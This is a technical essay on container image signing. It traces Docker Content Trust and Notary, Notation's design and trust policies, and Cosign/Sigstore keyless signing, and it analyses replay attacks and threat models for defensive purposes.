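A registry could offer Content Trust only if its operator also ran Notary. Docker's *Community Collaboration on Notary v2* lists Docker Hub, Docker Trusted Registry, Azure, IBM and the open-source registry Harbor as including it. Amazon's registry is not on the list, but it was the most common choice in AWS's 2020 survey, with 105 responses. Those users would have needed to run a Notary server themselves, which probably partly explains why 89% did not sign.

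To set up Notary, Elamin and Kierkels had to run two programs, each with its own database, and issue certificates for the server, the signer, the registry and the database system. Notary's web addresses differed from the registry's only near the end, so the students also needed a proxy that could read the whole address and send each request to the right place. The Notary project supplied some example setups, but none for Kubernetes. The students thought a company would have to involve its database administrators, cluster operators and security engineers.

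Another problem was that the Docker client's setting for choosing a Notary server applied to every registry. If an administrator set a machine to use the company's own Notary server, the machine could no longer pull images from Docker Hub unless that server also had signatures for them. The alternative was to give Notary and the registry the same host name, which is why the students needed the proxy.

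Elamin and Kierkels did not survey any organizations, and they called their list "probable reasons" for low adoption. Their account provides detailed, repeatable evidence of what deploying Notary involved, but it can't show how many companies tried Notary and gave up, or never considered it.

### Signatures that stayed behind

Many companies copy the images they use into their own registries, which may be close to the machines that run the images or have no internet connection. Docker admitted that it had not considered such copying very important when it designed Notary, and that users could not move signatures between registries.

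Suppose a company copies redis:3 from Docker Hub to registry.example.com/redis:3. The image and its digest stay the same, but the signature remains on Docker's Notary server under the original name. A client that pulls the copy looks for a signature under the new name and finds none. Copying the signature files wouldn't help, because Notary ties the check to the registry's location.

The company could sign the copy with its own key. Its machines could then confirm that somebody at the company had approved the image, but they could no longer check the original publisher's signature. If an employee had copied a malicious image, the company's signature on it would still be valid.

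### Kubernetes did not look

Docker built the signature check into its command-line client. Machines in a Kubernetes cluster download images without that client, so a developer could set DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST=1 on a laptop and the cluster would still run unsigned images. More than 77% of respondents to AWS's 2020 survey used Kubernetes in some form.

Cluster operators could add a signature check with an admission controller such as IBM's Portieris, which verified Notary signatures. General-purpose policy tools could do the same after a lot of configuration. Elamin and Kierkels found few other options, and Docker also mentioned the lack of a standard interface for checking signatures in its account of the problem. Even a company that signed all its images might therefore have had nothing in production that checked the signatures.

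This explanation and the default setting together probably account for more of the missing checks than the complaints about keys do. People who only checked signatures didn't have to manage private keys, and for Docker's official images they didn't have to run a server either. On a laptop, they could turn on checking by setting one environment variable.

### Doubts about the benefit

Cormack also wrote that most users were unclear about what Notary's security model gave them. Their uncertainty was reasonable. Wei and colleagues describe how, in 2018, someone with an ordinary Docker Hub account uploaded 17 images containing hidden cryptocurrency-mining software, which users pulled several million times. Content Trust would not necessarily have stopped this, because the uploader could have signed the images too.

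People who worried about such images could scan them instead. Between AWS's two surveys, the share of respondents who did not scan their stored images fell from 38% to 24.8%, while the share who did not sign stayed at 89%. The samples are small, and Amazon had added scanning to its registry in October 2019, which made scanning easy for many respondents to start. Still, respondents were adopting new security tools at the time without adopting signing.

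Elamin and Kierkels suggest that pinning digests would give a company most of the same benefits with less effort. This is true of images the company has already examined. But for every update, somebody has to find the new digest and decide whether to trust its source, and a signature helps with that decision.

The students also suggest that use was low because people were waiting for Notary's replacement, which several companies had begun to plan in late 2019. That can't explain the low use in the four years before then. It also fits poorly with the data from Docker Hub, where the share of signed tags rose from early 2020 until mid-2022.

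### The Docker Hub breach of April 2019

On 25 April 2019, Docker discovered that an intruder had accessed one of Docker Hub's databases. According to eWeek's *Docker Hub Breach & Impact* (2019), the intruder may have obtained data from about 190,000 accounts, fewer than 5% of the total. The data included user names and hashed passwords, which an attacker has to crack before using. It also included access tokens for GitHub and Bitbucket, where many publishers stored the source code that Docker Hub automatically built into images. Docker sent password reset links and disconnected the affected accounts from both services.

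Docker said the intruder had not compromised any official images and cited Notary signing as one of the measures protecting them. Microsoft confirmed that its official images on Docker Hub were safe.

Docker had designed Content Trust for threats like this one, but the signatures on official images could protect only users who had enabled it.

Signatures would also have helped publishers after the breach. In Dark Reading's *Docker Forces Password Reset for 190,000 Accounts After Breach* (2019), Wei Lien Dang of the security company StackRox advised users to verify every image they had uploaded in the past several weeks. Publishers who had signed their images could do this by comparing each tag's digest with the one in the signed list, but the rest needed some other record of the correct digests.

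### What moved the signing rate

If publishers had avoided signing mainly because they saw no benefit, a widely reported breach of Docker Hub might have changed their minds. Schorlemmer and colleagues tested whether the breach affected signing with a quasi-experiment, a comparison in which researchers do not control who is exposed to an event. They compared the daily share of signed tags before and after the breach, allowing six months for any effect to appear. They ran the same comparison on Maven Central and PyPI to see whether signing had changed across registries.

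The table gives their results for Docker Hub. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, adjusted because they ran several tests. They required a value below 0.01. A larger effect size means a bigger change.

| Event | Date | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI plays down signatures on its website | March 2018 | 0.005 | 0.149 |
| Docker Hub breach | April 2019 | 0.021 | 0.129 |
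| Docker Hub changes its tag pages | September 2019 | below 0.001 | 0.392 |
| Attack on the software company SolarWinds | December 2020 | 0.021 | 0.122 |

The change to the tag pages met the threshold, but the breach did not. Neither Maven Central nor PyPI showed a significant change after Docker Hub changed its tag pages. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that a registry's own policies affect signing more than news of attacks does. They suggest that publishers may have signed more because Docker Hub had begun to display more information about each tag.

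It is unclear why the new pages would have had this effect. Docker's release notes for 5 September 2019 list digests, processor architecture, operating system and the user who last updated the tag as additions. Docker also updated the security scan summary for official images, but the notes don't mention signatures.

Docker made other changes within the same six months. On 19 September it introduced access tokens, which let a program log in without the account's password, and on 21 October it added two-factor authentication. Tokens could have made it easier to automate uploads and signing, though nothing in the study shows that they did. A few large publishers could also have started signing every build that winter. The researchers measured the share of tags that were signed, not the number of publishers who signed, so their results can't show whether a few publishers changed their behavior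 or many did.

The big increase began in early 2020, about four months after the new tag pages but more than eight months after the breach. Because of its six-month limit, the test could also credit the increase only to the tag pages, not to the breach. It would have missed the response of a company that decided to sign because of the breach but spent the rest of the year setting up keys and build servers.

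PyPI's decision to play down signatures on Python packages could not plausibly have affected container publishers, yet the test found a significant change on Docker Hub afterwards, slightly larger than the one after the breach. Changes of this size evidently occur for unrelated reasons, so the test can't rule out a small response to the breach. The increase after September 2019 was well over twice as large and is harder to dismiss as chance, but its cause is unknown.

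## From Notary v2 to Notation, 2019 to 2026

Docker could not repair Content Trust on its own because the companies that run registries had to agree on a design. A signature can follow an image from one registry to another only if both registries store signatures the same way. People from Docker, Amazon and Microsoft began planning a replacement, Notary v2, at a Kubernetes conference in San Diego in November 2019. Docker reports that eighteen people from eight companies, including Google, IBM and Red Hat, then met at Amazon's offices in Seattle, while others dialed in.

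The minutes of that meeting, held on 12 December, give 2020 as the target for a first release (Notary Project, *Notary v2 Meeting Notes Archive*, 2019). The first alpha came out in October 2021 and version 1.0 in August 2023. By then the developers had stopped using the name Notary v2. Notary Project's *Frequently asked questions* explains that some people had used it for the whole effort and others only for the signing tool. The effort is now called the Notary Project and the tool Notation.

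### What the new design had to do

*Notary v2 Outstanding Issues, Working Session* (Lasker and Cormack, 2020) set out the requirements. Steve Lasker worked on Microsoft's registry, and Justin Cormack maintained Notary at Docker. They wanted registries to store signatures with images, so that anyone who copied an image could copy its signatures too. Signing also had to leave the image's digest and tag unchanged. At the Seattle meeting, Miloslav Trmac of Red Hat had pointed out that OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, relies on those digests.

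Several parties had to be able to sign the same image. In the project's standard example, a fictional software company, Wabbit Networks, signs its image, and a public registry may add a signature to certify it. A customer, ACME Rockets, adds its own signature after copying the image into its private registry. Publishers also had to be able to sign offline, and customers had to be able to verify images in an air-gapped network, which has no internet connection. Private keys would stay in a cloud provider's key vault or a similar device.

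Lasker and Cormack also ruled out trust on first use, which offers little protection to cloud servers that start with an empty disk. Each machine therefore needs the right key or certificate in advance.

Notary v2's designers had not yet decided what kind of key to use. X.509 certificates, the kind websites use for HTTPS, tie a public key to an organization's name. But few people outside large organizations could easily get one for signing, and the free certificates that Let's Encrypt issues to websites don't work for that. Notation uses X.509 certificates anyway, which suits companies that already run their own certificate authority. A hobbyist can generate a certificate but then has to persuade every user to install it.

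Another aim was to check signatures by default. Cormack told the Seattle meeting that signing should be part of every tool and not require a separate one, and Docker's *Notary v2 Project Update* (2021) still listed default checks as a goal. This was hard to combine with the ban on trust on first use, because a client can't verify anything until someone specifies which signers to trust. Notation became a separate program, and its users have to write a policy before they can verify an image.

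### The argument over TUF

Early plans for Notary v2 still included TUF. In *Towards Notary 2.0*, Cormack proposed defining plain signatures first and adding TUF's metadata on top. In *Redesigning Notary in a Multi Registry World* (2019), Cormack said Notary's basic idea was right and blamed many of its problems on how Docker had fitted TUF to registries.

The best reason to keep TUF was that it protected against attackers who replay old versions or hide updates without forging a signature. Cormack noted that signing each package does not stop most of these attacks.

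In *Deep Dive*, Cappos and Puehringer (2019) based a second argument on stolen keys. They treated the expected damage from a key as roughly the probability of its theft times the impact. For that reason, TUF, which New York University professor Justin Cappos had helped create, gives little authority to the keys that are easiest to steal. With plain signatures, a thief who steals the one signing key can sign anything.

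Registries, however, don't work like the Linux package repositories that TUF's designers had in mind. Docker Hub had 386 tags for Ubuntu in 2020, and Lasker and Cormack counted five Ubuntu releases as current at the same time. A client can use TUF to confirm which image the tag 18.04 refers to, but not to decide whether to move to 20.04.

The participants also disagreed about how much a single set of TUF files should cover. Docker had given every repository its own root key, which Cormack now considered a mistake because it left users with too many keys. TUF's developers wanted one set of files for a whole registry, but some registry operators thought that scope was too large.

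Copying images between registries was probably the hardest problem. *Notary V2*, a Notary Project design note on revoking signatures, considers signed lists of approved digests, which resemble TUF's targets file. A customer who copied one image to a private registry would also have to copy the whole list and keep fetching updates. Every upload would change the list, and registries handle new objects better than changes to existing ones, because a change can take time to reach all their servers.

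Lasker and Cormack also worried about machines with no record of earlier downloads, which can't detect when an attacker replays an older version of the signed files. This objection is weaker, because in the earlier redis example the timestamp's expiry date limited the attack on a new client to 14 days.

The developers postponed TUF and then left it out. Notary Project's *Announcing Notary v2 alpha 1* promised TUF metadata in a future version. A separate Notary Project repository was meant to implement all of TUF inside registries, but nobody actively maintains it now. Notation's signature specification does not use TUF.

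Critics took the dispute to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees the project. The foundation's technical oversight committee (TOC) refused to separate Notary v2 from the original project and said Notary didn't have to follow TUF if TUF no longer met its goals. In a later complaint, critics compared the new effort to a takeover and said that a rival project outside the foundation, almost certainly Sigstore, had overtaken Notation. The TOC replied that projects govern themselves and that it does not pick winners. It also found that none of the complainants were former Notary maintainers. Separately, it told the project to clarify its documentation and undergo a security audit. The TOC settled who could make the decision but did not compare the security of the two designs.

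Both sides were partly right. Docker's version of TUF did fit registries badly, but the developers removed its protection against attackers serving old images without adding an equally automatic replacement. A talk at SigstoreCon (2024) presented a way to store TUF metadata directly in standard registries and protect against such attacks, so a design could probably have kept this protection and still worked well with registries.

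### What Notation signs

Notation signs a small JSON payload that describes the image's manifest. According to a maintainer's note on the Notary Project specification, the payload has a single key, "targetArtifact", whose four fields hold the manifest's media type, digest, size and optional annotations, such as a build number.

The payload has no field for the tag. The 2020 prototype did sign names, and its sample payload listed both net-monitor:latest and net-monitor:v1 with the registry's address. Without names in the payload, a signature stays valid when someone copies the image to another registry under a new name, which was not possible with Content Trust. But Notation also can't detect when someone moves a tag to another genuine image from the same publisher.

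Notation puts the payload in an envelope with the signature and two sets of attributes. In a draft on signature formats, also titled Notary Project's *Notary V2*, the developers write the signature as

s = Sign(K, m, μ),

where K is the private key, m is the payload, and μ is the set of signed attributes, such as the signing time and any expiry date. The other attributes stay outside the signature. They include the signer's certificates and any timestamp from an outside service, which has to be separate because the service creates it after the signature exists.

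This requirement ruled out JWT, a compact format common in web logins, because it has no place for unsigned attributes. The draft recommends a related format, JWS, in its longer JSON form. JWS had a poor security record. Some programs accepted messages whose header specified no signature algorithm, and others let an attacker substitute one algorithm for another, much like the fault that auditors found in Notary in 2015. The developers planned to accept only a fixed set of algorithms and to require the algorithm in the header to match the signer's certificate.

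They also considered DSSE, a simpler format that gives programmers fewer chances to make such mistakes. But it was not yet a published standard, it had no built-in support for certificates, and cloud companies would have needed extra security reviews to adopt it. Notation 1.0 supports JWS and COSE, a compact binary format, and stores the envelope in the registry as a separate object linked to the image.

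### Deciding whom to trust

Before verifying anything, a user sets up a trust store and a trust policy. The trust store holds certificates in named groups of three types: "ca" for certificate authorities, "tsa" for timestamping services, and "signingAuthority" for services that sign on a customer's behalf and also vouch for the signing time. Without this separation, somebody with an ordinary certificate from a trusted authority could pose as a signing service and give a false signing time.

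The trust policy is a JSON file that specifies which signers to accept for which repositories. Each entry contains a scope, a verification level, one or more trust stores and a list of trusted identities. A scope is either the full name of a repository or an asterisk for all repositories. Notary Project's *oci.go* rejects partial patterns such as `registry.example.com/*`, so a company that trusts different signers for different teams has to list repositories individually.

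An identity is the subject of a certificate, which includes the holder's organization and name. Users can enter an asterisk here too, to accept every certificate from the authorities in the trust store. This may be reasonable for a company's internal authority, but with a public authority, it would also accept a certificate that an attacker had obtained there.

The level determines which failures matter. The table follows Notary Project's *notation verify*, the documentation for the command.

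| Level | Verification fails if | Notation only logs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Any check fails | Nothing |
| Permissive | The signature doesn't match the data, or the signer is not trusted | An expired signature or a revoked certificate |
| Audit | A signature exists but doesn't match the data | Other failures, including an untrusted signer |
| Skip | Never, because Notation doesn't look for signatures | Nothing |

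Notary Project's tutorial *Create a trust policy and verify artifacts* shows how the verification levels differ, using a test image. One of the image's signatures expires after 30 seconds, and Notation then rejects it at the strict level but accepts it with a warning at the permissive level. Next, the user changes the policy to trust only a certificate that was not used to sign the image. Verification then fails at the permissive level but passes at the audit level.

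In the last case, Notation warns that the signer is not trusted but still prints "Successfully verified signature". A script that checks only for the success message would miss the warning.

### One verification, step by step

The project's sample policy applies to the repository localhost:5000/net-monitor and uses the strict level. It accepts certificate authorities from the wabbit-networks trust store and one identity, the signer "SecureBuilder" at wabbit-networks.io. Suppose a user asks Notation to verify the image with digest b94d…cde9 in that repository.

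1. Notation looks for a policy entry for this repository. An exact match takes precedence over an asterisk, and if Notation finds neither, it stops with an error.
2. It asks the registry for the signatures attached to b94d…cde9. By default, it examines no more than 100.
3. It opens the first envelope and uses the public key in the signer's certificate to check the signature. It also checks that the signed digest is b94d…cde9.
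4. It follows the chain of certificates from the signer to a root certificate in the wabbit-networks store, then compares the signer's subject with the trusted identity.
5. It checks any expiry date on the signature, and whether the certificate's validity period covers the relevant time.
6. It asks the certificate authority whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain.

The third step alone doesn't establish trust, because the certificate arrives with the signature and an attacker can supply both. Notation does this step first because it is fast, whereas checking for revocation requires network requests. If a signature fails, Notation can try the next one.

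Notation accepts an image with one valid signature, so even if Wabbit Networks and ACME's security team both sign it, ACME can't write a policy that requires both signatures. ACME would have to run two verifications with separate policies. Notary v1 was similarly limited in how many signatures it could require, although TUF was designed to allow more.

If the user enters a tag instead of a digest, Notation first looks up the tag's digest in the registry. It prints the verified digest and a warning that tags can be reassigned. The user should then deploy that digest, because a second request for the tag could return a different image.

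### Revocation, timestamps and plugins

Notation can check for revoked certificates in two ways. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), it queries the certificate authority about a certificate and gets a reply of about 2.5 kilobytes. With a certificate revocation list (CRL), it downloads the authority's signed list of revoked certificates, which can be tens of megabytes. CNCF's *Notary Project announces Notation v1.3.0 and tspclient-go v1.0.0* (2025) reports that version 1.3 added CRLs as a fallback for when OCSP is unavailable. The check is on by default.

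Both methods apply to certificates, so a publisher can't use them to withdraw a single image. In the design note on revocation, the developers proposed a separate "artifact revocation list" of digests, which the publisher would sign and renew regularly. The list would have restored part of what TUF offered, but it is not one of the two methods in version 1.3.

Revocation is also difficult in air-gapped networks. The design note called for a setting to let users fetch revocation lists from a server inside the network. The Notary Project FAQ says Notation has no built-in way to do this and recommends skipping the standard check and using an extension instead. Notation therefore meets the original requirement for offline use better for signatures than for revocation information.

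Since version 1.2, Notation has let signers request a signed statement of the time from an independent service, under a standard called RFC 3161. According to the Notary Project, a signature made while the certificate was valid can then pass verification after the certificate has expired. For example, a publisher might sign an image in March with a certificate that expires in June, and a user might need to verify it in September. Notation can't rely on the signer's own clock to show that the signature dates from March, because someone who stole the key later could have set a false date.

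Notation works with key vaults and signing services through plugins, which are separate programs that it calls when needed. Microsoft, for example, connects Notation to its Trusted Signing service, which provides short-lived certificates and timestamps. Users can also add their own verification checks through plugins. Plugins let a build server sign without storing the private key on its disk, which meets the requirement for cloud keys better than Notary v1 did, although an intruder on the server may still be able to use the vault to sign a malicious image.

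### An old image under a current tag

The loss of TUF matters most in the earlier redis example, where the publisher moves the redis:3 tag from the vulnerable 3.2.10 to the patched 3.2.11, and an attacker who controls a company's mirror moves it back.

With TUF, a client that has already seen the newer signed list rejects the old one, and a new client accepts it only until the timestamp expires.

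Notation queries the mirror for the digest of redis:3, receives the digest of 3.2.10, and finds a genuine signature from the publisher. If the signature has no expiry date and the certificate is still valid, verification succeeds even at the strict level. Notation prints a warning about tags, but it prints the same warning when nothing is wrong.

The project acknowledged this weakness in a public vulnerability record, Tenable's *CVE-2024-23332*. Its remedy is for publishers to give signatures short lifetimes and renew them regularly, and for users to enforce expiry with a strict policy. The table compares the options, assuming an attacker who can replay old files but has no signing keys.

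| Defense | How long a new client may accept 3.2.10 | Regular work |
|---|---|---|
| Notary v1 with its default timestamp | Up to 14 days | The Notary service re-signs one small file per repository |
| Notation without signature expiry | Until the certificate expires or the publisher revokes it, and possibly past its expiry if the signature has a timestamp | None |
| Notation with 14-day signatures and a strict policy | Up to 14 days after the publisher last signed 3.2.10 | The publisher re-signs every supported image |
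| A pinned digest for 3.2.11 | Never | The user finds and approves each new digest |

Short expiry dates can therefore give the same time limit as TUF, but they require many more signatures. If each of Ubuntu's 386 tags pointed to a different image, renewing every signature every two weeks would take about 10,000 signatures a year, while TUF would need 26 timestamps. The publisher would also have to use the main signing key for every renewal, whereas TUF uses a timestamp key that can't approve a new image.

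Missed renewals would also cause outages. A server restarting a good image would reject it if the publisher's renewal job had failed or nobody had copied the new signature to the company's registry. The permissive level avoids the outage by accepting expired signatures, which makes the attack possible again.

Pinning the digest of 3.2.11 stops the substitution, but the user has to learn about 3.2.12 from another source. Similarly, a publisher can sign the version number as a Notation annotation and the user can require the value 3.2.11, but only if the user knows which version to expect.

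The publisher could make clients that check revocation reject 3.2.10 by revoking the certificate that signed it, but it would first have to sign 3.2.11 and every other image it still supports with a new certificate. Using a different certificate for each release would reduce this work, and a service that issues short-lived certificates automatically makes that easier.

### Audits and flaws

CNCF announced Notation 1.0 as ready for production in August 2023. The release included seven specifications, which the Notary Project publishes in its repository with a threat model and audit reports. Before the release, the project underwent a security audit and fuzz testing, which feeds software large amounts of malformed input to find crashes. The developers fixed all the vulnerabilities that the audit and fuzz testing found.

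The security company Quarkslab later audited timestamping and CRL checks, the two main cryptographic features added after 1.0. *Notary Project completes its second audit* (Woeste, 2025) reports 11 findings: one of medium severity, one low and nine informational. Two of them received CVE numbers. According to CNCF, the audit produced no advisories for the library that requests timestamps, so the two vulnerabilities were probably elsewhere in Notation's code.

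Notary Project's *Notation v2.0.0-alpha.1* includes a fix that makes Notation check, while signing, whether the timestamping service's own certificates have been revoked. Without this check, a publisher could attach a timestamp from a service that was no longer trustworthy.

These audits are good evidence that the developers look for faults and fix them. The audits can't resolve the problem of the old redis image, because Notation works as designed in that case.

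### The 2.0 line and the project in 2026

The Notary Project released an alpha version of Notation 2.0 shortly before a conference in London in April 2025. *Announcing Notation v2.0.0-alpha.1* describes three main changes. Users can sign any file, such as a compressed archive, without putting it in a registry. Notation uses the newer standard method of attaching signatures to images by default. It can also download only recent changes to a revocation list instead of the whole list. The alpha does not bring back TUF or add a requirement for several signatures.

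Five months after the alpha, the Notary Project release listing showed 1.3.2, from the older line, as the latest. Silent Install HQ's *Notation CLI* lists the same version for Windows and describes its changes as dependency updates and small improvements to code and documentation. OpenSSF Scorecard (2026), an automated review of how open-source projects manage security, gave Notation 7.8 out of 10 in April. The score reflects practices such as keeping dependencies up to date, not how many people use the tool.

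## Cosign and signing without long-lived keys, 2021 to 2026

At the end of 2020, the companies planning Notary v2 still had only prototypes. Cormack, Lasker and Paul hoped to get it into production the following year (*Notary v2 Redesigning the Secure Supply Chain for Containers*, 2020). The developer Dan Lorenc wrote in Sigstore's *Cosign* that he had seen many questions about signing images and few good answers, so he had written a simple tool. Ecosyste.ms dates the tool's repository to 4 February 2021, eight months before Notary v2's first alpha.

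Cosign had much the same aims as Notary v2. According to Docker, the Notary v2 group wanted to add signatures to the OCI image specification and have all registries support them, which required many companies to agree. Lorenc instead used what registries already accepted. Cosign uploaded each signature as an ordinary object under a predictable tag, which worked immediately on Docker Hub and on Google's and Microsoft's registries. The README that Debian distributes with Cosign calls this method "hacky" but the only real option at the time.

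Cosign is part of Sigstore, an open-source project that Luke Hinds of Red Hat founded. In his announcement, Lorenc mentioned plans to connect Cosign to two Sigstore services, a certificate authority called Fulcio and a public log called Rekor. The first version used neither, and he didn't recommend it for anything critical.

### What Cosign took from Red Hat

For the signed data, Lorenc reused "simple signing", a format Red Hat had introduced several years earlier for people who didn't want to run a signing server for containers. In Red Hat's scheme, the signer writes a short JSON document containing the image's digest and signs it with OpenPGP, which Linux distributions use for their packages. Any web server can then distribute the result.

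The document has two parts, "critical" and "optional". *Container signature format* (Trmač, 2017) requires verifiers to reject a signature if the critical part contains any field they don't recognize, but recommends that they ignore unknown fields in the optional part. If a later version adds a new restriction to the critical part, older software will therefore reject the signature instead of overlooking the restriction.

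Cosign kept this layout but replaced OpenPGP with a single modern algorithm, ECDSA on the P-256 curve. In Trmač's specification, the critical part includes a name such as docker.io/library/busybox:latest, which the verifier compares with the name it expects. Cosign, by contrast, protects the digest but not the tag, unless the publisher adds the tag as an extra signed field and the user asks Cosign to check it.

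With that field, Cosign can detect a tag that someone has moved to a different build. Like Notation, though, it still accepts a replay of the outdated redis:3.2.10 from the earlier example. The README suggests adding timestamps to prevent this, but publishers and users would have to set that up themselves.

### Signing with an ordinary key pair

In the simplest mode, the publisher generates a key pair with Cosign, which encrypts the private key *sk* with a password. Lorenc thought the encrypted file should be safe to keep in a code repository, as long as the password was stored elsewhere. To sign, the publisher gives Cosign the key and the image's digest *d*. Cosign writes a JSON payload *m* containing *d*, computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*), and uploads *m* and σ to the registry.

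A user who has the public key runs `cosign verify --key cosign.pub` with the image's name. Cosign fetches the signatures, checks them against the key and compares the signed digest with the image's. As with Notation, verification succeeds if at least one signature is valid.

Signing with a key in Cosign is much easier than using Content Trust, mainly because Cosign leaves the hard parts of key management to the publisher. According to an early Sigstore README, Cosign does not distribute, expire or revoke public keys. The publisher has to get the right public key to every user and, if someone steals the private key, persuade them all to replace the public key. Cosign can also sign with a private key held in a hardware device or a cloud key service, which makes the key harder to copy. This may be enough for a company that signs and verifies only its own images.

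### Keyless signing, step by step

Distributing keys is harder for public projects because they have users they don't know. Sigstore addresses this by letting users check a login identity instead of a key. This is usually called keyless signing, which is slightly misleading because the signer still uses a private key, but only once.

Suppose a project stores its code on GitHub as example/payroll. When a developer marks version 2.1 as ready, GitHub's build service, GitHub Actions, runs release.yml, which builds the image and starts Cosign at noon on 1 March. The steps follow Sigstore's *Threat Model* and *Security model*.

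1. Cosign obtains a login token from GitHub, a short signed statement that identifies the repository, the workflow file and the version tag. The token uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), the protocol behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. A person signing from a laptop logs in through a browser instead.
2. Cosign generates a key pair in memory.
3. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio. Fulcio checks that the token is genuine and prepares a certificate that ties the key to the identity in the token. The certificate also names the issuer, meaning the service that vouched for the identity. Suppose it is valid from 12:00 to 12:10.
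4. Fulcio enters the certificate in a public certificate log, which returns a signed receipt, and includes this receipt in the finished certificate.
5. Cosign signs the payload containing the image's digest.
6. It sends the hash of the payload, the signature and the certificate to Rekor. Rekor records them and returns its own signed receipt with the time, 12:01.
7. Cosign uploads the signature, certificate and Rekor receipt to the registry. It never writes the private key to disk or sends it to Sigstore, so the key disappears when the program ends.

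Keyless signing leaves no signing key on the build server for an attacker to steal later. But an intruder who controls the workflow while it runs can request a token just as the project does, so keyless signing would not have stopped the attackers who hijacked Trivy's release process. PyPI, which uses the same method, warns publishers that they still have to limit who can trigger their workflows.

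### What the verifier checks

A user who wants to verify payroll:2.1 gives Cosign the expected identity and issuer. The issuer is GitHub's token service. The identity is `example/payroll/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/tags/v2.1`, with GitHub's address in front. Cosign then performs these checks:

1. It loads the current public keys of Fulcio, Rekor and the certificate log.
2. It checks that Fulcio signed the certificate, and that the identity and issuer are the expected ones.
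3. It checks the receipt from the certificate log.
4. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, and compares the signed digest with the image's.
5. It checks that Rekor's receipt is genuine and belongs to this signature, and that the recorded time, 12:01, falls within the certificate's validity period.
6. It checks a proof that the log contains the entry, either by asking Rekor or by using a proof stored with the signature.

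The identity in this example ends with the version tag, so an older release would fail the check, but the user has to change the expected identity when version 2.2 comes out. Cosign also accepts a pattern that matches every version tag, which is more convenient but lets an attacker serve an old release.

### Why an expired certificate still counts

Someone who verifies the image in 2030 will find a certificate that expired at 12:10 on the day of signing. Like Notation with a timestamp, Cosign compares the validity period with the time of signing instead of the current time. The condition is

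*t*₀ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₁,

where *t*₀ and *t*₁ are the start and end of the validity period and *t* is the time in Rekor's receipt. The receipt shows that the signature already existed at 12:01, while the certificate was valid, and that remains true in 2030. If someone had managed to copy the private key and made another signature at 12:30, Rekor would have recorded 12:30 and Cosign would reject it.

This argument depends on Rekor recording the right time and keeping its records. Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree so that later changes can be detected. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, *h* = H(*left* ‖ *right*), and repeats until one root hash remains, which it signs. To prove that an entry is in the tree, Rekor supplies the neighboring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the root. The proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* entries, or about 30 for a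 billion.

If Rekor's operators altered or removed an old entry, the new root would be inconsistent with the roots they had signed before, but only someone who had kept an earlier root could notice. The operators could also show different trees to different people, so monitors have to compare roots with one another.

### How Sigstore distributes its own keys

The first step of verification requires authentic copies of Sigstore's public keys, and an attacker who can replace those keys can forge everything else. Sigstore distributes the keys with TUF, which Notation's developers left out of Notation.

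Five people from different companies and universities hold the root keys offline, and three of the five must sign any change to the top-level keys. If someone steals Fulcio's key, the keyholders can publish metadata that withdraws it and records when the theft happened, so earlier signatures remain valid. TUF's expiry dates also prevent an attacker from supplying outdated Sigstore keys indefinitely.

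Sigstore uses TUF only for its services' keys. Publishers don't need to maintain TUF files, which removes much of the work Content Trust required. However, users get no evidence that an image is the latest one.

Users also need a trustworthy copy of Cosign. Sigstore's *Installation* tells them to check their first download with a separate TUF client and the encryption tool OpenSSL, because they can't rely on an unverified copy of Cosign to verify itself. Probably few people do this by hand.

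### A signature from anybody

Suppose an attacker who controls a company's mirror replaces the payroll image with malware and signs it with Cosign, logging in with a new Google account. Fulcio issues a genuine certificate for that account, and Rekor records the signature. Every cryptographic check succeeds, and the only sign of trouble is that the email address in the certificate is unrelated to the payroll project.

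Early versions of Cosign let users verify an image without specifying whose signature they expected. A successful result then proved only that somebody with an acceptable login had signed the image. Omitting the identity was worse than omitting the public key in the older mode, because Cosign couldn't check key-based signatures without the key.

Cosign 2.0 made both the identity and the issuer mandatory for keyless verification, as Sigstore's *Cosign 2.0 Released!* explains. The issuer matters because a careless or malicious identity provider could vouch for an email address that belongs to somebody else. If a user trusts alice@example.com only when Google has confirmed the address, mistakes at other providers do not affect that user.

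The requirement doesn't ensure that users choose sensible values. They can still pass a pattern that matches any identity and any issuer, which restores the old problem, much like an asterisk in a Notation policy.

Version 2.0 also made keyless signing the default when the user supplies no key. Before that, users had to switch it on as an experimental feature. Sigstore had declared its public services ready for general use in October 2022, when Hinds said in an OpenSSF announcement (2022) that adoption had far exceeded the project's expectations.

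### Depending on logins and on Sigstore

Keyless signing replaces the risk of a stolen key with the risk of a stolen account, and adds several services that users must trust. The table summarizes Sigstore's threat model.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| One login account | Sign as that account |
| An identity provider | Sign as any identity the provider covers |
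| Fulcio | Obtain certificates for any identity from any provider |
| Rekor | Make signatures from outside a certificate's validity period look valid, or deny that real entries exist |
| Enough of Sigstore's root keys | Replace all of the services |

Sigstore recommends two-factor authentication for every account that signs software, but Fulcio can't enforce this because OpenID Connect offers no way to check whether an account uses it. Replacing a long-lived key with an account login still makes sense for many publishers. Their code already depends on their GitHub account, so an attacker who takes it over can probably publish malicious software even if the publisher has a separate signing key. Switching makes less sense for a company that already keeps its keys in secure hardware.

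The dependence on one central service has also drawn criticism. On a security mailing list, Simon Josefsson wrote that signatures without transparency don't work against practical attacks, but that Sigstore suffers from complexity. Funk (2025), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, asked in reply whether Sigstore didn't require a central Rekor server.

According to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, publishers can post to as many Rekor logs as they like. Organizations can also run the whole system privately, but they must then operate extra servers again, as with Notary v1. Most public projects will therefore rely on the shared service. Sigstore aims to keep the public log available 99.5% of the time, which allows for about 44 hours of downtime a year. An outage can delay a release that needs a new signature, but users can still verify images whose proofs they already have.

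*Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) proposes having the central service generate the one-time keys, so that its operators could refuse to sign for a compromised build system. Sigstore's operators, by contrast, never see the signers' private keys. The proposal would give the service more control and make users even more dependent on it, although the difference is smaller than it seems because an intruder in Fulcio can already get a certificate for any identity.

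### Names in a permanent public record

Before a person signs without a long-lived key, Cosign warns that the log may include their email address and that nobody can remove it later. The log has to be permanent to be useful as evidence, so Sigstore can't delete entries on request.

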